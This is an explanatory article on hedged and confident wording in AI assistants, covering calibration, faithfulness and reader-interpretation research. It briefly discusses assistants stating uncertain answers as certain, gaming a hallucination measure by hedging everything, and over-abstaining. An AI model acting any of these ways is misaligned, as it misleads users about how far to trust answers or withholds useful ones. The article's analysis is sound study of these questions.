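# Confident and hedged wording in AI assistants: should users be able to turn hedging off?

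## What hedging is, and what users ask for when they ask for none

Hedging is the use of words that mark a claim as less than certain, such as "probably", "I think", "as far as I can tell" and "about". Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* cites a count that found one hedge every fifteen seconds in some conversations between people. AI assistants, the chat programs built on large language models, also hedge, and some users want them to stop. A user can make a hedge-free request by typing "no hedging, just answer" once, or by saving the instruction as a setting for every later conversation. It is not obvious what the user wants from such a request, because hedges serve several purposes and only some of them inform the reader.

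### One question and six answers

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether the engine in a particular used car has a timing belt or a timing chain. Belts and chains do the same work, which is to keep the valves in step with the pistons. A chain is metal and usually lasts as long as the engine. A belt is rubber, and the owner has to replace it on a schedule; in many engines a belt that snaps lets the pistons strike the valves, and the repair can cost more than the car is worth. The assistant favours "chain", with 70% confidence. It could answer in any of these ways:

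| Form | Answer | What a reader can gather about the 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | "The engine has a timing chain." | No sign of doubt |
| Hedge | "The engine probably has a timing chain." | Some doubt, amount unclear |
| Number | "I am 70% sure the engine has a timing chain." | The figure itself |
| Booster | "The engine definitely has a timing chain." | Certainty, which is wrong |
| Disclaimer | "The engine has a timing chain. AI can make mistakes." | Nothing specific to this answer |
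| Abstention | "I don't know whether it has a belt or a chain." | Doubt, but not which way the assistant leans |

A booster is a word that marks a claim as certain, and a flat statement has neither a booster nor a hedge. A disclaimer is a general warning not tied to any one claim, so it could appear unchanged under an answer about the capital of France. In an abstention, the assistant declines to answer.

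The 70% is the assistant's internal confidence, meaning how strongly the model favours an answer. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, measured it in two ways. They read the probability that a model gave to each option in a multiple-choice question, and they asked the model the same question many times and counted how often it gave each answer. By the counting method, an assistant that answered "chain" in 70 out of 100 attempts would have an internal confidence of 70% in that answer.

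Expressed confidence, by contrast, is how sure a reader would think the speaker is, judging by the wording alone. To measure it, Terranova and colleagues showed AI-written answers to native speakers of seven languages and asked for a lower and an upper bound on how likely the model seemed to think its answer was correct. In the table, internal confidence is the same in every row, but expressed confidence varies widely. Neither quantity is the same as being right, since a model can strongly favour a wrong answer. The example assumes, though, that about seventy of every hundred answers the assistant favours at 70% are correct. Researchers call this match between internal confidence and accuracy calibration, and real assistants often fall short of it.

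A register is a manner of speaking that can change while the content stays the same. "The engine has a timing chain" and "Yep, it's a chain" differ only in register. Much of the disagreement about hedge-free answers is over whether "probably" is also a matter of register, like formality, or part of what the assistant has to report.

How much the wording matters depends on who is asking. Someone who is just curious about engines loses very little by believing the wrong thing about this one. But suppose the person asking bought the car at 95,000 miles without its service book. If the engine has a belt, the replacement is probably overdue. An owner who is told it has a chain will skip the job, because a chain would mean there is nothing to replace.

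Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that an overdue belt has a one-in-five chance of snapping before anyone next inspects it, and that a snapped belt does $4,000 of damage. If there is a 30% chance that the engine has a belt, the expected loss from skipping the job is 0.3 × 0.2 × $4,000, or $240. An owner who reads the flat statement as 98% certain that there is no belt would put the loss at 0.02 × 0.2 × $4,000, or $16. The owner could settle the matter by spending ten minutes with the manufacturer's service schedule. That is worth doing to avoid a $240 risk, but many people would not bother for $16.

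### Hedges that blur the content and hedges that weaken the commitment

The term entered linguistics largely through *Hedges* (Lakoff, 1973), which defined hedges as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Lakoff was interested in categories with blurred edges. People rank robins as better examples of birds than chickens, and chickens as better examples than penguins, so Lakoff proposed that "a penguin is a bird" is true to a degree, somewhere between 0 and 1. A hedge changes that degree. "Sort of" raises middling values and lowers high ones, so "a penguin is sort of a bird" is true or close to it, while "a robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin simply is one.

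This definition covers words that blur meaning and words that sharpen it, such as "very" and "strictly speaking", which are both on Lakoff's list of hedges. "Probably" and "I think" are not on the list, although Lakoff called it far from complete. According to Viadrina's *Hedging*, an introduction to the research, many later linguists narrowed the term to words that weaken. They also widened it to cover doubt about a whole claim, which makes the term useful for discussing AI assistants.

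In the early 1980s, Ellen Prince, Joel Frader and Charles Bosk used recordings of doctors talking to one another to distinguish two kinds of hedge, which they called approximators and shields. *Some Perspectives on Hedging* (Petcova, 2017) reproduces their example, which hedges the sentence "His feet were blue" in both ways. A doctor who says "His feet were sort of blue" is using an approximator, because he is sure of what he saw but the color wasn't quite blue. If he says "I think his feet were blue," he is using a shield, because he means ordinary blue but is unsure whether the feet were that color.

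Approximators include "sort of" and words that round a figure, as when a doctor gave a baby's weight as "approximately three point two kilograms". Shields include expressions of the speaker's doubt, such as "as far as I can tell", and phrases that attribute the claim to someone else, such as "according to her estimates". *Hedging in Written Academic Discourse* (Marta, 2017) explains that Bruce Fraser made much the same distinction in 2010 under other names. Propositional hedging affects the content of a claim, and speech act hedging affects the speaker's commitment to it.

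Some hedges make a claim less exact, while others signal that the speaker is not fully committed to it. Suppose a fuel tank holds 42 litres. Someone who says "It holds about 40 litres" is right, and may be completely sure. Someone who says "I think it holds 40 litres" has given a wrong figure, though without fully committing to it.

Deleting "about" produces a stricter claim, which is false, while deleting "I think" leaves the claim unchanged but makes the speaker sound more certain. An assistant that changed "replace the belt at around 60,000 miles" to "replace the belt at 60,000 miles" would be offering false precision, which few users who complain about hedging are likely to want. Their complaint must mostly concern shields, such as "I think". In the question about the engine, the assistant can hedge only how sure it is, because the engine either has a chain or doesn't.

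The linguist John Skelton, whom Viadrina quotes with approval, thought the distinction was "sustainable only in the abstract", applying more to sentences on a page than to how people talk. Ayine uses it to analyse World Health Organization bulletins in *The role of plausibility and attribution shields in disease outbreak*, but grants that a single hedge can both make a statement less precise and reduce the writer's commitment to it.

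Another difficulty is that the same word can be a hedge in answer to one question but not another. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) gives an example in which someone asks who left the party and hears "Jane probably left the party." The answer is Jane, and "probably" weakens the speaker's commitment to it. If the question had been who *probably* left, the same sentence would be an unhedged claim about likelihood.

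These objections seriously weaken any attempt to sort words into two groups, but they do much less to weaken the idea that the words have two jobs. It still makes sense to ask whether a particular "probably" means the speaker is less than sure. But an assistant can't honour a request for no hedging by simply deleting every word on a list, because "probably" is sometimes the whole answer, as when a user asks how likely it is that the engine has a chain.

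### Hedges that carry no doubt

Many hedges serve to be polite rather than to express uncertainty. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, whose theory of politeness Petcova summarises, gave the example "You really should sort of try harder," where "sort of" softens a criticism. Fraser warned that people speaking a second language can seem rude if they leave such hedges out.

Speakers also hedge to protect themselves. If the claim turns out wrong, they can point out that they only said "perhaps". Van Elswyk accepts that this happens but argues that it can't be the purpose of hedging. Listeners gain nothing from a speaker's self-protection, and if hedges did nothing else, listeners would have reason to distrust any hedged claim. On van Elswyk's view, hedges survive because they alert listeners to the risk that the speaker doesn't know.

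The argument moves quickly from what benefits listeners to why a habit persists, and a reader may doubt that every feature of speech has one such purpose. Van Elswyk's contrast between hedges and openings such as "Don't hold me to this, but" is still useful. Speakers use these openings to try to shift the blame for an error. The openings are not hedges, because they don't indicate how well the speaker knows what they are claiming. "AI can make mistakes" looks much more like one of these openings than like "probably".

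### Four things "stop hedging" can mean

An instruction like "stop hedging" could be a request for any of four changes, and they have very different costs.

The mildest request is to drop empty filler. An assistant might write "It's worth noting that, generally speaking, this engine would tend to have a timing chain" when it is almost certain of the fact, because it writes that way about everything. Hedges are filler when they don't vary with the assistant's confidence. If an assistant gets 80 out of 100 answers right and puts "probably" in all 100, a reader who sees the word should still expect the answer to be right 80% of the time, so the reader loses nothing if it is deleted.

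If the same assistant puts "probably" in 16 of its 80 right answers and 12 of its 20 wrong ones, then 16 of the 28 answers with the word are right (57%), as are 64 of the 72 without it (89%). The reader can use both the word and its absence to judge how likely an answer is to be right. Deleting every "probably" would leave the reader with 100 answers, 80% of them right, and no way to tell which to check.

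A user may instead be tired of disclaimers. A warning that appears under every answer can't help anyone tell the good answers from the bad ones. It may inform a newcomer once, but after that almost nothing is lost by removing it. Some sentences that look like disclaimers should be kept, however, because they give advice about the specific claim. For example, the owner with the missing service book needs the sentence "The manufacturer's service schedule will list a belt if there is one."

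A user who asks for a best guess instead of an abstention is asking for more information. If the assistant replies "My best guess is a chain" instead of "I don't know", the owner learns which way it leans and still knows that it is guessing. Information is lost only if the assistant states the guess as fact, because the reader then can't distinguish it from a claim the assistant has good grounds for.

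Finally, the user may want the assistant to sound certain whatever its confidence. This is the request that removes information about the particular answer. If the assistant is 70% sure of its answer about one engine and 99% sure of its answer about another, it words both the same way, and the owner can't tell which one to check against the service schedule. The assistant can comply by leaving out every mark of doubt, or it can go further and add "definitely". Adding "definitely" misstates the assistant's confidence outright, but philosophers dispute whether the bare sentence does too.

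The user may not have decided which of the four they want. "Just tell me" fits them all, and someone who saved the instruction while asking trivia questions may have forgotten it by the time they ask about the car. If an assistant dropped the filler and the disclaimers and answered "Probably a chain", it would fully satisfy some of these users, but others would object to the "probably".

Those who object raise two questions. The first is how confident or tentative wording affects readers, including whether they believe the answer, whether they act on it and what they come to think of the assistant. The second is whether it is honest for an assistant that is 70% sure to say "The engine has a timing chain" because the user asked it to talk that way. Neither the effects on readers nor developers' published rules can settle the second question alone.

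## When an assistant's wording matches its confidence

An assistant that is 70% confident in the answer "chain" and writes "probably a chain" seems to have matched its wording to its confidence. Researchers judge this match by three standards, and an assistant can meet any one while failing the other two. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Discrimination measures whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. Faithful uncertainty compares the wording of each claim with the model's internal confidence in it, whether or not the claim is true.

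### Calibration and discrimination

Perfect calibration means that stated confidence equals the share of correct answers at every level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition as:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

The vertical bar means "given that". Checking every possible level would take an endless supply of answers, so researchers sort the answers they have into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, with fuller bins counting for more:

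ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ ÷ N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nᵢ is the number in bin i, cᵢ is their average confidence, and aᵢ is the share of them that are correct. A perfectly calibrated assistant scores 0.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph, but there is a simpler way to understand it. Pick one correct answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the probability that the correct one had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

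AUROC = (H + ½T) ÷ (C × W)

C and W are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, H is the number of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, and T is the number of ties. A score of 1 means that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers at 90% internal confidence and 50 at 30%, and it is right at exactly those rates. So 45 answers in the first group and 15 in the second are correct, or 60 in all. (An answer at 30% can still be the best guess if the question has many possible answers.) The assistant could report its confidence in any of these ways:

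| What the assistant conveys | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "60%" every time | 0 | 0.5 |
| "90%" or "30%", as appropriate | 0 | 0.81 |
| "100%" in place of 90%, "80%" in place of 30% | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Full certainty every time | 0.40 | 0.5 |

In the second row there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher figure in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, and 750 pairs tie. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) ÷ 2,400, or about 0.81. In the third row the stated figures are too high by 10 points for half the answers and by 50 points for the rest, so the error is 0.30. The AUROC stays the same because the answers are still ranked in the same order.

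If an assistant is right 60% of the time and says "60%" about every answer, its confidence matches its average accuracy, but its user can't tell which answers to check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use nearly the same example in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* to argue that good calibration isn't enough to eliminate errors.

The assistant in the third row is more useful than its calibration error suggests. A user who kept a tally would eventually find that it is right 30% of the time when it says "80%", and could correct for that. A tally wouldn't help with the assistants in the first and last rows, because their wording never varies. An assistant that strictly follows a request not to hedge also behaves like the one in the last row, if readers take a flat statement as a sign of certainty.

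In real models too, two sets of confidence estimates can score about the same on one measure and differently on the other. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the probabilities that a forecasting language model wrote down with those from a probe, a simple statistical tool that estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. The two had almost identical AUROCs, 0.756 and 0.758, but the calibration error was 0.093 for the written probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. When the model wrote 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it wrote 75%, it was right 44% of the time.

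Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. This score also rewards discrimination. In the example above, saying "60%" every time scores 0.24, while saying "90%" or "30%" scores 0.15, although both are perfectly calibrated. A model could therefore get a better Brier score by separating right answers from wrong ones more sharply, without being better calibrated.

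### Matching the wording to the model's own confidence

Calibration and discrimination both compare a model's confidence with whether its answers are correct. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define an answer as faithful if the wording of each claim matches the model's confidence in it, whether or not the claim is true.

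They estimated internal confidence from 20 repeat answers, counting those that contradicted the original:

internal confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ 20)

They counted contradictions instead of differences because models often add detail. "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" are different answers to "Where was Barack Obama born?", but they don't conflict.

For expressed confidence, which they call decisiveness, they had a second model act as judge and rate each claim from 0 to 1. The score for the answer is then:

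faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − internal confidence| over its claims

Suppose the judge rates "definitely a chain" at 1.0, "probably a chain" at 0.7 and "it might conceivably be a chain" at 0.3. If the assistant's internal confidence is 70%, the three answers score 0.7, 1.0 and 0.6. So an assistant can lose points for hedging too much or too little.

The method depends heavily on the judge. Yona and colleagues compared the judge's ratings of common hedges with a survey of the probabilities people attach to those hedges, and the two generally agreed. They also labelled the contradictions for 100 answers themselves, and the confidence scores from their labels correlated at 0.97 with the judge's.

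A simple average over many answers would overrate a model whose internal confidence is usually high. If its internal confidence were always 95%, it could sound certain every time and average 0.95. To avoid this, the cMFG score (short for "conditional mean faithful generation") is calculated by sorting the answers into ten bins by internal confidence, averaging the faithfulness scores within each bin, and giving every bin equal weight. A perfectly faithful model scores 1. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, because the gap between its wording and its internal confidence ranges from close to 0 in the top bin to close to 1 in the bottom bin.

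A 2024 test measured how well five GPT and Gemini models matched their wording to their confidence on two sets of factual questions. When asked in the ordinary way, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but most scores barely changed, and the models often hedged answers they were sure of and stated uncertain ones without hedging.

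Newer models have done only somewhat better. In 2026 Yona and colleagues put the typical range for leading models at 0.5 to 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.61 for GPT-5, 0.66 for Gemini-3-Flash and 0.70 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, even with prompts designed to make their wording more faithful. These three scores use a revised measure, cMFG*, because the original can be distorted when a model's internal confidence falls within a narrow range.

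The original score can also be well above 0.5 when an assistant's wording ignores its confidence. An assistant that worded every answer as a fifty-fifty guess would score 0.75, because its average gap would be 0.25. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) treat 0.5 as the score for wording that ignores confidence, which is correct for an assistant that always sounds certain but not for this one. A cMFG of 0.7 therefore doesn't show that a model's hedges follow its confidence.

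*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 30 models how confident they were in particular answers and compared their replies with their internal confidence. On average, the link between the two was weak.

A judge could misread a model that uses hedges in an unusual but consistent way. For example, a model might write "perhaps" whenever it is 90% sure, and a reader who knew this could still tell how confident it was. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested for this kind of consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, the study averaged the model's internal confidence over all the sentences containing it, then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. The predictions were off by an average of 8 to 16 percentage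 points within the same set of questions and 12 to 29 points on a different set. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so even a reader who knew them would learn little about the model's confidence from its choice of hedge.

Most models ranked their hedges in a fairly consistent order across sets, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. Without it, the average rank correlation between sets (1 means an identical order) fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. This suggests that, for several models, whether they hedge is a steadier signal than which hedge they choose, and it is the signal that users lose when they ask for no hedging.

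Asking an assistant to state its confidence as a percentage may not make that confidence better calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that the model's internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by counts from repeated answers, then confidence expressed in words, and finally confidence stated as a number.

The gap seems fixable. Liu and colleagues trained two small models to attach a confidence score to each sentence, which raised cMFG* from 0.60 to 0.84 for one model and from 0.54 to 0.83 for the other. Another model then turned the scores into hedges with almost no loss. Because the wording is added in a separate step, a developer could adapt it to each user's taste without retraining the model that produces the scores.

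### Abstaining, hedging and what counts as a hallucination

A developer who wants fewer wrong answers could have the assistant abstain whenever it is unsure. In 2026 Yona and colleagues simulated this using 25,000 artificial answers, 75% of them correct, with nearly perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut wrong answers from 25 to 5 per 100 questions, the simulated assistant had to discard 52% of its correct answers, which left 36 questions answered correctly and 59 unanswered.

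The exact figure depends on how confidence is assumed to be spread over right and wrong answers, but somewhat better discrimination wouldn't solve the problem. At an AUROC of 0.85, the assistant would still lose about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Published results for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

The assistant could answer all 59 unanswered questions with a suitable hedge, and 39 of those answers, about two in three, would be correct. Yona, Geva and Matias prefer this option. They propose to count only confident errors as hallucinations, a word that many researchers use for any false statement a model makes up. An error with an appropriate hedge would count as "a hypothesis offered for consideration".

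Under this definition, telling an assistant not to hedge can create hallucinations without changing its underlying answers. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure the engine has a chain, but it actually has a belt. "Probably a chain" is then a mistaken hypothesis, while "The engine has a chain" is a hallucination.

Because the proposal doesn't count hedged errors as hallucinations, an assistant could reduce its hallucinations to zero by putting "possibly" in front of everything. The proposal also requires faithful wording, which rules out hedging a claim the assistant is sure of. But this protection works only if evaluators measure faithfulness too, since a falling hallucination rate could just mean more hedging.

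The right wording is harder to choose when a model is confidently wrong. In their 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues imagine a model that firmly favours a falsehood because it learned from conspiracy channels. If its wording were faithful, the model would state the falsehood firmly, but to be calibrated it would have to hedge heavily about something it does not internally doubt.

The 100 answers show the same conflict if the assistant's internal confidence is 95% for each one, it says "95%" every time, and 60 are right. Its wording is perfectly faithful, but its calibration error is 0.35 and its AUROC is 0.5.

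Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked models the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning and measured how much the meanings varied. Inconsistency was a useful warning of error, with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. The method catches a model that names the right target of a cancer drug on one attempt and the wrong one on the next, but it misses misconceptions that the model absorbed in training and repeats every time.

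Yona, Geva and Matias call the remaining errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. They see adding knowledge as a complement to faithful wording, which they argue is the more achievable goal. Faithful wording only requires a model to detect its own confidence and put it into words, whereas flagging every error would require it to determine which of its answers are true.

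This reply is a fairly convincing defence of the model's honesty, because the model isn't hiding any doubt from the user. It does little for the owner whose belt snaps after the model says "chain" in wording that faithfully reflects its high confidence. On this account, a user can infer from a confident answer that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, but still needs some other reason to think that such answers are usually true.

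### Judging an assistant by its behaviour and its readers

Outsiders often can't see a model's internal probabilities, and sampling every answer 20 times is expensive. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II*, use only what a model writes. Their Epistemic Honesty Quotient comes from 3,000 questions that a model should mostly be unable to answer. Some concern invented people or places, some concern events after the model's training, some concern very obscure facts, and the rest concern a document with the relevant words blacked out. The score is:

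EHQ = 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance of flat falsehoods + 0.25 × (1 − ECE)

Restraint is the share of questions on which the model hedges or abstains. The second part is the share on which it does not give a false answer without hedging. The calibration error covers only its unhedged answers. The 14 models scored from 0.31 to 0.81.

Some models did well on one part and poorly on another. Claude 4.5 Haiku held back on 86% of the questions but scored only 0.58 for calibration when it answered flatly. GPT-5.4-mini held back on 28% and scored 0.63. The weights reflect the researchers' view of which failures are worst, and someone who mainly wants best guesses might choose different weights.

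The larger problem is that the automatic classifier often failed to recognise hedges. Two people labelling the same 560 answers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The classifier agreed much less with the final human labels, with a kappa of only 0.41, and made models look less restrained than they were. The same four models still ranked highest under the human labels, so the broad ranking is more believable than the exact scores.

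Earlier researchers had used "linguistic calibration" for single claims whose wording matched their chance of being true. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the term to whole passages and based it on readers' forecasts. Someone reads a passage and later assigns a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The language model that wrote the passage is linguistically calibrated if those forecasts are calibrated. In their example, a doctor reads an AI-written note giving 60% confidence to one diagnosis and can plan for the others as well.

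Researchers first trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on summaries of its own repeated answers, so that a claim appearing in 90% of the answers was stated with about 90% confidence. They then rewarded the model for passages that led a simulated reader to assign a high probability to the correct answer. The reward was the logarithm of that probability, which penalizes confident errors heavily. It is −0.11 when the reader gives the correct answer a 90% probability and −2.30 when the reader gives it 10%.

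Human readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the model's text than from that of a version trained only to be accurate, and their answers were about equally accurate with either. But readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the experiment doesn't show how an expert would combine the text with other knowledge.

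## How readers interpret words such as "probably"

An assistant can choose a suitable hedge and still mislead, because readers interpret hedges differently. An assistant that is 70% confident can reasonably say "probably a chain", but one reader might take that to mean 55% and another 90%. Using the earlier figures for the chance and cost of a snapped belt, the first reader would put the expected loss from skipping the job at $360 and the second at $80, while the assistant's 70% gives $240.

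### Intelligence reports and climate reports

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed on the phrase, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds it stood for. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

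Kent and a colleague responded with a table of five phrases. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that this gave language a false precision. Kent disagreed but conceded that many readers were poets too, and would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. "Probable" may be one of the safer choices, since a survey in David Wark's companion article, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on it and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

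The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, publishes a scale much like Kent's. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested it on 223 volunteers, who read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with it. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also click to open the official scale, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence.

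| Phrase | Official meaning | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence didn't include a range, the volunteers' median estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same. Estimates also varied widely, with a quarter of the volunteers putting "very likely" below 70%. Some of the "unlikely" sentences contained a second negative, which may have confused people, although the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

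Giving volunteers access to the official scale helped only a little. The share of their ranges that fell entirely within the official ones rose from 6% to 14%. Printing the range in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. It also reduced the average gap between a person's lowest and highest values for "very likely" from 26 points to 16.

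A later study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Budescu (2016) wrote in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that people in every sample interpreted the probability phrases as closer to 50% than intended. According to a news report by Verma, Howgego and Padma, 27% of participants understood the phrases correctly from the words alone, compared with 40% when probability ranges were printed beside them.

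Surprisingly, most people missed a meaning printed in front of them. Budescu told the reporters that participants' beliefs about the climate may have influenced their answers. That is plausible, but the 2009 study found no consistent link between people's estimates and their attitudes to climate change.

An organisation can also redefine its words to match ordinary usage. Budescu's team based new cut-off points on how Americans used the four phrases, then tested them on British and Australian responses. About 40% of those responses agreed with the new definitions, against 26% for the official ones. Some of that gain may come from the wider ranges given to the two extreme phrases, since a wider range takes in more responses. Still, the result is a good reason for developers to choose an assistant's hedges by studying its readers instead of writing a glossary and hoping readers learn it.

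One IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need to change the wording. He told the reporters that policymakers from 195 countries had understood it and raised no serious objection. But people who misread a phrase have no reason to object to it. Budescu and colleagues describe an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone else uses a word as they do. Kent's board had issued 28 estimates before the one that prompted the official's question.

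### Speakers prefer words and listeners prefer numbers

Most people still use words to express uncertainty. Budescu explains that words seem more natural, and that people avoid exact figures because they can suggest a precision the speaker doesn't have. But when someone else is giving the estimate, people tend to prefer numbers. Erev and Cohen reported this mismatch in 1990, and Wallsten and colleagues did in 1993. Psychologists call it the communication mode preference paradox.

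Speakers may prefer "probably" because it doesn't commit them to a figure and is hard to prove wrong, while listeners with a decision to make may prefer a figure because it is more useful. Speakers can also adapt. *Learning to communicate risk information in groups* (Ting and Wallsten, 2008) describes an experiment by Erev, Wallsten and Neal in which forecasters learned to use words or numbers, depending on which earned their group more on average.

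AI assistants learned to write largely from text by people, so their habit of saying "probably" may reflect what suits writers rather than readers. People's use of the word is therefore weak evidence that users want to read it. Some users who ask for no hedging might be happy with an answer such as "Chain, 70%", which drops the vague word but still tells them how likely the answer is. These studies looked at people advising other people, though, and their results are averages, so they can't show what a particular user of an assistant would choose.

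### Building a dictionary of hedges

If readers disagree about what a hedge means, choosing an assistant's wording requires knowing the spread of their interpretations as well as the average. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a dictionary that records both. They collected hedges and boosters from language models, ranging from "my random guess is" to "without a doubt". Another model put each expression into 20 sentences that a rater couldn't check, such as "The neighbour is home", so that only the wording would matter. Three small language models stood in for readers and scored, from 0 to 100, how confident each sentence sounded. Each model scored every sentence three times, giving up to 180 scores per expression.

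The researchers then fitted a beta distribution to each set of scores. This is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, and two numbers, α and β, set its shape:

average perceived confidence = α ÷ (α + β)

strength of agreement = α + β

An expression with α = 7 and β = 3 and one with α = 70 and β = 30 both average 70%. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically fall from the average, is about 14 points for the first and 5 for the second. To convey 70%, an assistant should choose the second expression.

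To reword an answer, the system first estimates how confident the model is. The most effective method was to sample 20 answers, group them by meaning and take the share in the largest group. That share tends to be higher than the model's accuracy, so the system adjusts it with a formula fitted to questions whose answers are known:

adjusted confidence = σ(w × logit(raw confidence) + b)

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), σ converts the result back to a probability, and w and b are the fitted numbers. Suppose a model answers "chain" in 18 of 20 attempts, so its raw confidence is 90%. If w is 0.6 and b is −0.47, the adjusted confidence is 70%. The system shortlists the 30 expressions whose averages are closest to 70%, then picks the five whose whole distributions fit best. A language model then rewrites the answer to match the tone of those five expressions.

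Yeh and colleagues tested the system with five models on three sets of questions. With the 20-answer method, rewriting reduced the average calibration error by 50%, 59% and 45%. Telling the models to hedge when unsure usually did little. On a reading test, for example, that instruction lowered the error for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.389 to 0.381, while rewriting lowered it to 0.137.

Discrimination improved less, with average AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.64, from 0.50 to 0.59 and from 0.61 to 0.66. The system was much better at lowering an overconfident tone than at showing readers which answers to doubt. It also made some results worse. A second score measured how much the truth would surprise readers, and is highest when they all agree that a wrong answer sounds confident. For GPT-OSS-20B on one set of questions, this score roughly doubled when the system took its confidence estimate from the original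 wording instead of from repeated answers.

No people judged the rewritten answers. The three models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human scores on a separate set of sentences, so the models seem reasonable stand-ins for an average reader. But the same models scored the dictionary and graded the results, so the system may have partly learned to fit peculiarities in their scoring. There is also little reason to think that the spread among the three models' scores matches the disagreement among people.

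### Differences between languages

In a seven-language survey by Terranova and colleagues, 7 to 10 native speakers rated 80 answers in each language. The average gap between a speaker's lower and upper bounds was 23 points in English, 22 in Italian and 29 in Hindi.

For about 11% of the answers, the speakers' ranges formed separate groups that didn't overlap. In many of these splits, one person disagreed with the rest, but some were real differences of interpretation. "There's a chance this is correct" divided the English speakers. A quarter of the Japanese answers produced a split, including an answer that meant "I can't assert it, but it may be A." Some speakers took its two hedges together to mean almost no confidence, while others took them to mean low to moderate confidence.

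Kent had noticed the same difficulty with "we believe it likely that". If "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75% and a reader multiplied them, the phrase would mean only 56%. Kent thought that only "likely" should count, but readers of an assistant's "I think it's probably a chain" have no such rule.

Italian and Hindi speakers perceived more confidence in the most doubtful answers than speakers of the other five languages. Japanese speakers perceived the least confidence in the most confident answers. An assistant that translated its hedges word for word could therefore convey different levels of confidence in different languages. But a model wrote the answers separately in each language, so differences between the sentences may account for some of the results. The large IPCC study avoided this problem by translating the same eight sentences, and it found that printing numerical ranges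 made interpretations more similar across languages.

People may also differ in how they act on a hedge once they understand it. Neil Rathi, Dan Jurafsky and Kaitlyn Zhou studied overconfident models in five languages in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025). Terranova and colleagues cite this study as evidence that reliance on AI varies significantly by culture.

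### Words, numbers or both

The best argument for numbers is that "70%" leaves much less room for interpretation than "probably". A number also means the same thing in Hindi and Italian, and the car's owner can use it directly to estimate expected loss.

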